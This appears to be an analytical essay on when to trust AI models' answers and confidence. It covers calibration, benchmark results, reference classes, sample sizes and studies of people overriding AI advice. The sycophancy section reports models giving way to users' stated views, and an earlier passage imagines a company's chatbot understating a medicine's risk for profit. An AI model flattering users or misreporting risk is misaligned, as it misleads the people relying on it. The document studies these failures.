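Even a model that is right more often than you may not be fully trustworthy. Suppose half of all pairs of medicines are harmful when taken together, and the model is right 90% of the time but always gives 99% confidence. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, you should avoid any pair with more than about a 2% chance of harm. When the model answers "safe", its confidence implies a 1% chance of harm, which is below that threshold, but the real chance is 10%.

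If you let the model's probabilities decide, then in 100 pairs you will have 5 misses and 5 false alarms, for a total loss of 255. If you ignored the model, your own 70% accuracy would never make you sure enough to take a pair. You would avoid all 100, with a loss of 50. The more accurate source leads to a loss five times as large because it is overconfident. (As the two models compared earlier showed, a more accurate source can also do more harm simply because it makes the wrong kind of mistake.)

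Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee total trust either. Suppose the model now gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. If you think the medicines are safe and the model gives a 90% chance of harm, your probability of harm should rise to only 79%, as in the original medicines example, while total trust would require at least 90%.

This makes a difference only if your action threshold is between 79% and 90%. If you need one of the medicines so badly that you would stop taking it only if harm was more than 85% likely, the model's figure would lead you to stop when you should continue. Most people would stop at a much lower risk, and for them the model's figure would lead to the right choice here. You therefore don't need total trust for most purposes. To let a model decide a question, you need to trust it only at the threshold for that decision.

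You can test this if you have a record of the model's answers. If your threshold is 10%, more than 10% of the pairs to which the model gave a higher chance of harm than that should have been harmful, and less than 10% of the others. The record should include only pairs about which you would have had the same opinion as you have now, because your opinion is also evidence of how likely harm is.

### Does the adviser share your aims?

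The equivalence between trusting an expert's probabilities and letting the expert decide assumes that the expert would pursue your aims. *Deference Done Better* compares deferring to someone with giving them power of attorney, but it measures every outcome by how good it is for you, so the expert contributes only the probabilities. A real adviser with that power might have different aims.

When a model recommends an action without giving a probability, the recommendation reflects some view of how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a company worried about lawsuits designs its chatbot to warn against any pair of medicines with more than a 1% chance of harm. If your own threshold is 10%, and the chance of harm is 5%, the chatbot will give you the wrong advice even if its estimate is perfect. You can avoid this by asking for the probability and applying your own threshold.

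That works only if the probability is reported honestly. Bokros sets aside insincere authorities, but they are a serious problem if whoever runs the chatbot profits from your decision. A company paid to promote one of the medicines would have a reason to understate the risk. The chatbot's good record on other medicines would then be weak evidence about this one, because the company had no reason to distort those answers.

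## How accurate and how well calibrated are current models?

Most examples so far have used invented figures, such as a model that judges 90% of medicine pairs correctly. Measured success rates for recent models range from about 10% to 100%, depending on the task. The most useful tests also record what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, or how confident it is in its answers.

### Facts from memory

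*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, law and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and made them hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. For example, one question is about the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place. The models can't search and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A separate model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

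The test produces three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model doesn't get right.

In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8 and the highest accuracy was 39%. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

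Models have improved greatly since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking firm that runs the test, released a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered net scores by 2 points on average. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it is wrong on about 12% of questions and gives a partly right answer or none on the other 9%.

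When Fable doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon does this only 4% of the time, but it gets far fewer questions right.

### When is the more cautious model better?

Comparing the two models as advisers requires Argon's accuracy, which the table assumes is 50%. That was its accuracy on the older version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its accuracy on the new version can't be much higher. When Artificial Analysis released that version, the best net score of any model it had measured, including Argon, was 48. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Argon would have scored higher than that if its accuracy were much above 50%.

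| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 50% |
| Wrong | 12% | 2% |
| Partly right or no answer | 9% | 48% |
| Share right, leaving out the row above | 87% | 96% |

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to you, a wrong one costs L, and a partial answer or no answer is worth nothing. Fable is then worth 0.79 − 0.12L per question and Argon 0.50 − 0.02L. The two are equal when

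L = (0.79 − 0.50) / (0.12 − 0.02) = 2.9.

Argon is the better adviser if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. If Argon's accuracy were only 45%, the threshold would be about 3.5 times. Fable is the better choice for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, but Argon is better when a wrong answer could put you in hospital.

The calculation undervalues Argon if you can use another source when it declines to answer. Suppose looking the answer up is worth half as much as getting a right answer immediately. The break-even point then falls to about 1, so Argon is better whenever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

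You may, however, be able to make Fable more cautious by asking how confident it is and ignoring answers below some threshold. If this removed at least 10 of its 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and no more than 29 of its 79 right ones, Fable would be at least as good as Argon however heavily you penalize wrong answers. The test doesn't record stated confidence, so we can't tell from it whether this would work.

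The net score counts a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right one is good, so models with similar scores can differ widely in how often they are wrong. On the older version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 43 and Argon had 42. But Astra was right on 63% of questions and wrong on about 19%, while Argon was right on 50% and wrong on about 7.5%. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, you would be better off following Argon than asking no one, but worse off following Astra.

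### Confidence on multiple-choice questions

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. For every answer, the model also had to give the probability that it was right. A quarter of the questions were about how objects move, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were calculations, and a third set asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

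The table shows the results for five of the models and for one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Lower Brier scores are better. The last column shows the score each would have received by giving their own average accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
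| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasn't the best calibrated. The Brier scores are weak evidence for this, since Claude's lead disappears when you round them, and a Brier score also depends on accuracy. A smoothed measure of calibration alone supports the conclusion better. It puts the typical gap between confidence and accuracy at about 6 percentage points for Claude and 11.5 for Gemini. Claude's errors were also mostly on the safe side, because it tended to give too little confidence.

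The last column shows how much varying its confidence from answer to answer improved each model's score. The improvement was 0.079 for Claude and 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so you would learn more from Claude's confidence about which answers to doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence added nothing, and Flash-Lite's was misleading, although Flash-Lite was one of the newest models tested.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Random guessing scores that well only because the low stated confidence matches the low accuracy. One of the five models, Claude Opus 4.1, was right 67% of the time, so its advice would still be more useful than a random guess.

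All of these models are now old. The questions are also unlike most of what people ask, and a model that is well calibrated on questions about kiosks might not be on questions about medicines. The test does show that accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano were both right about 71% of the time, but their Brier scores were 0.183 and 0.133 respectively.

### Confidence about unsolved problems

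In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, with web search and several copies running in parallel.

Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that had already been settled and five that were misstated. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs. That is impressive, but the model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%. If that had been well calibrated, the model would have settled about 54.

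| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 you would get by stating 50% for every problem. But the probabilities were useful for choosing between problems. A problem the model solved had a 71% chance of having a higher stated probability than one it didn't. Picking the 17 problems with the highest stated probabilities would have got you four solutions, compared with about two if you had picked 17 at random.

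The study probably overstates how overconfident the model is in general, because the model chose the problems itself. Even if its estimates were right on average across all open problems, with some too high and some too low, the problems with the highest estimates would mostly be ones it had overestimated. The evidence that it can rank problems is also weaker than it looks, since five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely linked problems.

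A model could also be very bad at predicting whether it will solve a problem but good at judging an answer it already has.

### Confidence after a search

Many people now use models as agents, which search through files or websites in many steps before answering. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one model from each of six companies on 41 questions about an invented archive of financial documents. To decide whether a fund could buy more of a security, for example, a model had to find the rules in force on a certain date, the right clause and the fund's current value. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole archive. It also had to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

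The table covers answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 from the model whose confidence varied least and the model whose confidence was most informative.

| | Answers at 90 or above | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole archive | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 95% |
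| Claude Fable 5, whole archive | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 89% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence in this test, it was right about 82% of the time. You could correct for that, but nearly every answer would still have the same figure. Fable 5 was close to calibrated at the top of its confidence range but less consistent lower down. It was right on 65% of the answers it gave with 80 to 89% confidence, but on nine of the ten it gave with 60 to 79%.

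Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the whole archive came with a confidence of 80 or more. This figure alone isn't evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% every time would give all its wrong answers at 90%. To judge overconfidence, you need to know how often answers with that confidence are right, as shown in the table.

The scoring was also too harsh. Sánchez's automatic marker sometimes rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring lowers the 72% to about 50%. Two of the 41 questions were also faulty. The models were therefore probably less overconfident than the table suggests, though many confident wrong answers remained under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

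### Which questions are like yours?

To apply any of these figures to your own question, you have to decide what kind of question it is. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is right on 68% of HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 extremely hard academic questions, but on 78% of those that mainly need reasoning and 58% of those that mainly need knowledge. If yours is a hard question of fact, the 58% is more relevant than the overall 68%.

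You could narrow the class further, to facts about chemistry or about one compound, but each step leaves fewer questions for estimating accuracy. Statisticians often compromise by starting with the figure for the wide class and adjusting it using results from the narrow one. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions about medicines, but on only 6 of 10 about heart medicines. You might treat the 90% as if it were 18 right answers out of 20. Adding the 6 out of 10 gives 24 out of 30, or 80%. If the model had been right on 60 of 100 questions about heart medicines, the same method would give 78 out of 120, or 65%.

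The choice of 20 is a judgement about how much the model's accuracy varies between subjects. If it varies a lot, the wide class is a poor guide and should be given the weight of fewer than 20 questions.

The reference class problem remains unsolved, but the choice of class matters only if it would change what you do. If you would follow the model at any accuracy above 75%, and every reasonable class gives an accuracy between 80% and 92%, you don't need to decide which class is right. If some classes give 60% and others 90%, you have a good reason to check the answer.

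Even a single reply can contain kinds of statements that differ greatly in accuracy. While helping Sánchez write up the audit, Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results along with three false statements about how the study worked. This is only one case, but the correct numbers could easily have made the rest seem reliable.

### Test questions and real questions

A test score can understate or overstate a model's accuracy on the questions you ask. AA-Omniscience uses deliberately hard questions and tests models without search, so Fable 5.2 probably answers far more than 79% of everyday factual questions correctly.

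But test questions are also unusually clear. The system that Jackson and colleagues built removed ambiguity from each question before using it. To a question about which case dealt with a certain point of contract law, it added that the Privy Council, a British court, had decided the case in 2020. A real user would be more likely to type the original version, and could get an accurate answer about a different case from the one they meant.

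Real tasks also involve more irrelevant material. All six models in Sánchez's audit did worse with the whole archive (68% to 81% correct) than with only the relevant documents (83% to 89%), although with the two faulty questions removed, only two of the drops were clearly larger than chance could explain. The number of steps mattered more. With the whole archive, the models correctly answered at least 92% of questions designed to need two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those designed to need five.

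The model you use may also differ slightly from the one tested. Companies let users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer, and published scores often come from the highest setting. On Artificial Analysis's combined index of nine tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much. Effort seems to matter less for recalling facts. Fable 5.2's net score on AA-Omniscience is 67 at the highest setting and 64 two settings down.

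Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, and many companies sell access to their own copies. Some save money by compressing the model or limiting the length of its answers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 of these services with copies of the same models that the firm ran itself, and 24 services did measurably worse.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best net score on the new version of AA-Omniscience on 27 October 2026. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked that model first, and Fable 5.2 has since overtaken both.

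### Small samples

You can avoid many of these problems by testing the model on your own questions, but you will need more questions than you might expect. If a model gets 18 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could reasonably be from 68% to 99%. At 68%, it would have about a 2.5% chance of getting 18 or more right, and at 99% it would have a similarly small chance of getting 18 or fewer. The range narrows to 82% to 95% with 90 right out of 100, and to 88% to 92% with 900 out of 1,000.

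Rare errors are easy to miss. A model that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 questions, since 0.97^100 is 0.048. As a rule of thumb, if you find no errors in n answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n.

A small test is also a weak basis for deciding whether the model is better than you. Suppose the model gets 18 of 20 questions right and you get 15 of the same 20. Only the questions that exactly one of you got right help show which of you is better. Say there are five of these, four that only the model got right and one that only you did. If you were equally good, one of you would still lead by at least four to one on five such questions 37.5% of the time.

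Asking the same question several times doesn't make the sample much bigger. Sánchez collected 123 answers from each model in each condition, but they came from only 41 questions, and a model that misreads a question once will often misread it again. Small samples also make it hard to correct a model's stated confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved three (38%) of the eight conjectures to which it gave an 80% to 89% chance of success, but even if the eight problems were unrelated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

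### When the model leans towards your view

A model can also be less accurate for you than in a test if you have told it what you think, because language models tend to agree with their users, a fault called sycophancy. If a model is likely to agree with you even when you are wrong, its agreement is weaker evidence that you are right.

In the example of the two medicines, you are right 70% of the time, and the model is right 90% of the time when you haven't told it your view. Your errors are independent of the model's, and harmful and safe pairs are equally common. If you state your view in the question, the model agrees with you in some of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed.

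| How often the model gives way | 0% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It disagrees with you | 34% | 24% | 14% | Never |
| You are right when it agrees | 95% | 85% | 78% | 70% |
| It is right when it disagrees | 79% | 79% | 79% | – |
| Its overall accuracy | 90% | 84% | 78% | 70% |

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but when it disagrees with you, it switches to your answer 30% of the time. It then agrees with you in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 93% of the cases where you are right, and in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37% of the cases where you are wrong. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that you are right by 93/37, or about 2.5, instead of the 9 you would get if it never switched. If it always switches, it agrees with you whether or not you are right, so you learn nothing from asking it.

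If a sycophantic model gives way equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, the disagreements that remain are as likely to be right as they would be without the sycophancy. If it gives way less often when it has good evidence, they are more likely to be right. A sycophantic model's disagreement is therefore worth taking seriously.

University of Arizona News' *Study* describes tests of seven models, all now old, in long conversations that included repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative prompts. All seven were more likely to accept false statements about obscure topics, where you are also least likely to notice the mistake. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so the final answer depended on when the conversation stopped. Four of the seven corrected all their errors when they had a second chance, so a changed answer isn't always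 a bad sign.

The simplest precaution is to ask a neutral question, such as whether the two medicines are safe together, before you give your opinion. If you have already given it, you can start a new chat and claim to hold the opposite view. If the model agrees with you both times, its answers are not evidence for either view.

You should still tell the model any relevant facts, such as that you have kidney disease, but you can leave out the conclusion you drew from them.

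### When the presentation of a question matters

A model's accuracy may also depend on how you present a question. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about medicines correctly when they are worded like exam questions, but only 80% when the same questions seem to come from a worried patient. A test made up of exam questions would then overstate the model's accuracy for worried patients, and the model's answers might give them no sign of the difference.

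Testers can look for such effects by changing only the presentation of a question. Artificial Analysis now includes a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when someone reorders or rewords the options, or negates the question. You can run a similar test by asking whether two medicines are safe together and then, in a new chat, whether they are harmful together. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong.

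## Can people tell when to overrule the model?

If you can tell which of your disagreements with a model you are right about, you can be more accurate than the model by overruling it only in those cases. Otherwise, you will do better by always following whichever of you is right more often.

### How good your overrides have to be

When you and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of you is right. Each time you override the model, you therefore either correct a mistake or make one, so your accuracy is

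model's accuracy + share of questions where you rightly override it − share where you wrongly override it.

When a question has two possible answers, overriding the model beats always following it only if more than half of your overrides are right. With more than two possible answers, you may also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect your accuracy, so your right overrides only have to outnumber the ones that reject a right answer.

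This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a dangerous pair of medicines is nine times as bad as a false alarm, you should override the model's "safe" when you have more than a 10% chance of being right, but its "harmful" only when that chance is above 90%.

In the original medicines example, you are right in 7 of every 34 disagreements and the model in the other 27. If you picked your overrides at random, only 21% of them would be right. To get above half, you have to override more readily when you are right than when the model is:

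P(override when you are right) / P(override when the model is right) > P(only the model right) / P(only you right).

Here the right-hand side is 27/7, so you would have to be 3.9 times as likely to override the model when you are right as when you are wrong. The table gives the corresponding ratio for other models, assuming you are right 70% of the time and your errors are independent of the model's.

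| Model's accuracy | Random overrides that are right | How many times as likely you must be to override when you are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 21% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 11% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 2% | 42 |

If the model is only as accurate as you are, overruling it will improve your accuracy as long as you have any skill at choosing when to do it. If the model is right 99% of the time, even someone with good judgement about when to overrule it should hardly ever do so.

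### Meehl's broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same things, such as whether prisoners would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Guo, Wu and colleagues write in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (2025) that later reviews agree that statistical models are often more accurate than experts on average.

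Meehl also described a case in which you should overrule the formula. Suppose it gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should predict that he will stay at home. The broken leg is nearly decisive, you can be sure that it happened, and it is so rare that the formula doesn't take it into account.

People may override the formula too often because they mistake irrelevant facts for reasons as good as a broken leg. Suppose the formula predicts a cinema trip on each of 1,000 evenings and is right on 900 of them. The professor has a broken leg on five of the other 100, so if you override the formula only on those five, you will be right 905 times. But suppose you also override it on 50 evenings when he looks tired, and tiredness makes no difference to whether he goes. You then correct five more mistakes but replace 45 right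 predictions with wrong ones, which leaves you with 865 right.

A formula can't take a broken leg into account, but you can tell a language model about one and ask again, as with the kidney disease earlier. You would then need to override the model only if you had good reason to think it still gave the new fact too little weight.

### Too many overrides, or the wrong ones

How often you follow a model is a poor measure of how well you use it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), people judged 12 loan applications with advice that was right on eight of them. Someone who followed the advice on eight applications and overrode it on four could have got all 12 right or only four, depending on which ones they overrode.

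Researchers often call reliance "appropriate" if people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Guo and colleagues argue in their earlier paper on measuring reliance that this definition is misleading, because it depends on facts people didn't have. If you always follow a model that is right 90% of the time, you will accept wrong advice on 10% of questions. That counts as over-reliance under the usual definition, even though you may have had no way of doing better.

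Their own method starts from the baseline and benchmark described earlier, which are the results of the better fixed policy and of ideal case-by-case choices. It also works out the best result anyone could get while overriding the model exactly as often as you do. This splits your shortfall into two parts:

- Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the best result possible with your number of overrides. It comes from overriding too often or too rarely.
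- Discrimination loss is that best result minus your actual result. It comes from overriding in the wrong cases.

The table applies this to the earlier example with 600 questions. You and the model disagreed on 204 of them, and you felt sure of your answer on 28 of those.

| What you do when you disagree | Right answers | Best possible with as many overrides | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
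|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override when you feel sure (28 times) | 550 | 550 | 0 | 0 |
| Never override | 540 | 540 | 10 | 0 |
| Override 28 times at random | 524 | 550 | 0 | 26 |
| Override 102 times at random | 480 | 495 | 55 | 15 |

The person in the third row overrides the model 28 times, exactly as often as an ideal chooser would, so their whole loss comes from picking the wrong cases. If they can't learn to pick better, they should stop overriding the model altogether, which would raise their score from 524 to 540. The best number of overrides depends on how good a person is at choosing them.

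Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three earlier experiments, all with AI systems that predate today's chatbots. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people without it only 51%. In almost every comparison, always following the AI worked better than letting people decide with its advice. Even an ideal chooser would have done only slightly better than always following the AI, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, then to beat always following it, they would have had to be more than six times as likely to override it in disagreements where they were right as in those where they were wrong.

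In the second experiment, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either did alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the AI more often than an ideal chooser would have, but nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't clearly help.

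In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who had the AI's advice did better than people alone when they gave probabilities, but the advice made little difference when they answered yes or no.

These results may understate how well people chose. The benchmark mostly came from a calculation that lets the ideal chooser learn too much from the outcomes of the cases in the experiment. But Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

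### How people do with advice

In a large 2024 meta-analysis of such experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the people or the AI working alone, although they did better than people without AI. The experiments they reviewed predate current models.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in ten data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time on average. People disagreed with it in about a third of cases, and when they did, the AI was right more often (21% of all cases) than they were (13%).

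People overrode the AI 66% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. They were 1.2 times as likely to override it when it was wrong as when it was right, but they needed to be about 1.6 times as likely (21/13) to do better than always following it. By these figures, about 43% of their overrides were right. That would make them about 73% accurate with the advice, compared with 69% without it and 77% if they had always followed the AI.

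People who were good at the task without help were no better than others at telling right advice from wrong. This weakens the case for letting the most skilled people overrule the AI most freely, though they may still have more reason to do so because they are right more often.

Berger and colleagues tested another procedure, in which a person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they don't, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides. In all ten data sets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

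The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. By my calculation from these averages, however, the procedure is about 77% accurate, the same as always following the AI. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The procedure may therefore be most useful where the law or common sense requires a person to make the final decision.

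Overrides don't always do harm. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with advice from an AI and a banker who had the final say. The bankers' involvement didn't lower the quality of the advice. The bankers may have made good changes as often as bad ones, or they may have changed very little.

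### When the advice is wrong

People in those ten data sets were too reluctant to change their minds, but in other experiments people accepted almost anything a chatbot told them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some could get answers from a language model, and all could decline to answer.

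People who had no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% right with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. In the first experiment, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 36% to 6%.

The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that asking a chatbot makes people less accurate in general. Three stronger models failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone who trusted a chatbot because of its usual record might have been reasonable to do so. But people with AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

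People were more careful when money was at stake. In some groups, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could avoid a loss by declining every question. In the third of the paper's four main studies, they saw a reminder of these stakes before each question. With money at stake, people with AI asked for its advice less often and got 16% of questions right instead of 11%. They declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without AI.

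Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and a chatbot they had secretly set up to be right on some and wrong on others, so the experiment could show whether people can tell good advice from bad. According to Evidence Investor, people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 73.2% of the time. The problems came from a test in which the obvious answer is usually wrong, so people may have found the chatbot's mistakes unusually tempting.

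An experiment on investment choices allows a rough estimate of how accurate advice has to be before it helps. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between investment providers, one of which was always the cheapest overall. The 3,700 participants earned more for better choices (University of Bayreuth, 2026). Right advice from a chatbot raised the share of people who chose the best option by just over 20 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by almost 30.

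If people responded in the same way to a chatbot that was right a share q of the time, its advice would improve their choices on average when

20 × q > 30 × (1 − q),

which means when q is above 60%. A chatbot that was right 55% of the time would be right more often than not, but people would choose worse with it than without it. The exact figure applies only to this task, and people might become more cautious once they noticed mistakes.

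Whether people trust AI too much or too little seems to depend on the situation. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, people generally had an answer of their own, and the advice was usually a label or a probability. Many people knew nothing about the details of the films, so they had no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people again used good advice less than they should have.

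People can also follow advice only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people chose a pension portfolio after seeing one of two AI recommendations. The riskier one offered 3.12 percentage points more expected return but considerably larger ups and downs. People who saw it chose riskier portfolios than those who saw the other, but the two groups' choices differed less than the recommendations did.

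### Learning when to trust a model

People can learn which models to trust if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Each person then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes per question. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth tested how much people still trusted it.

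When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they didn't see the answer, they went along with the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Jones and colleagues don't treat that second difference as a real advantage for either model, so these people showed no sign of having noticed which one was reliable.

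Four answers are quite strong evidence here. If you start by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, a model that has been right four times out of four has a 5 in 6 chance of being right next time, and one that has been wrong all four times has a 1 in 6 chance. On a two-option question, the opposite of what the second model recommends is therefore usually the better choice. People with feedback moved in the right direction, but a third of them still resisted the helpful model.

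The people without feedback had a much harder task, because Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong. In a preliminary test, people answered only 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. If your answers are no better than chance, your disagreement with a model is almost no evidence about whether the model is right. People ask chatbots questions like these, and often never learn whether the answer was right.

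A conversation was also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, and people trusted language models more than human advisers (83% compared with 65%). Arguing for the truth made a model more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answers. So if a chatbot's argument changes your mind on a subject you know little about, that is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

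You can also improve your overrides by getting better at judging your own confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with feedback, then with an image-recognition program that was 94% accurate, and finally took a test on their own. One group saw the program's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the program's verdicts.

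Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their stated probabilities typically differed from the true frequencies by about 25 percentage points at first and about 20 by the end. (These figures are the square roots of the calibration part of the Brier score.) The novices at first gave far too many answers near 0% or 100%, and they seem to have learned from the cautious program to give less extreme ones.

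But this group didn't improve more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. All three groups started at about 69% accuracy and gained roughly three percentage points. Better calibration could still help you decide when to override a model, because it would stop you from treating a hunch as near certainty. The experiment didn't test this, since people took the final test without the program.

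### Counting the same evidence twice

Even someone who knows exactly how accurate they and the model are can combine the two answers badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

They give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, it rises to 83%. If they instead relied on the same blood test and always gave the same answer, the second flag would add no information and the chance would still be 6.5%. In that case, a doctor who took the AI's flag as independent confirmation would overestimate the chance of disease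 by a factor of nearly 13.

In the paper's model, you and the AI each estimate a number from a set of clues, and the loss is the average squared error. The strength of your information is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Doubling the number of equally good clues doubles your precision. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that you already have.

Let P be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, H yours, A the AI's, and s the overlap. Your expected loss is 1/(P + H) if you decide alone, and the AI's is 1/(P + A). If you combine your estimates but ignore the overlap, the loss is

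1/(P + H + A) + 2 × s × A/(P + H + A)².

The first part is the loss you would have if the AI's clues were all new to you, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The table gives the losses when P and H are both 1 and you already have 60% of the AI's clues.

| AI's precision | You alone | AI alone | Together, ignoring overlap | Together, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
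| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

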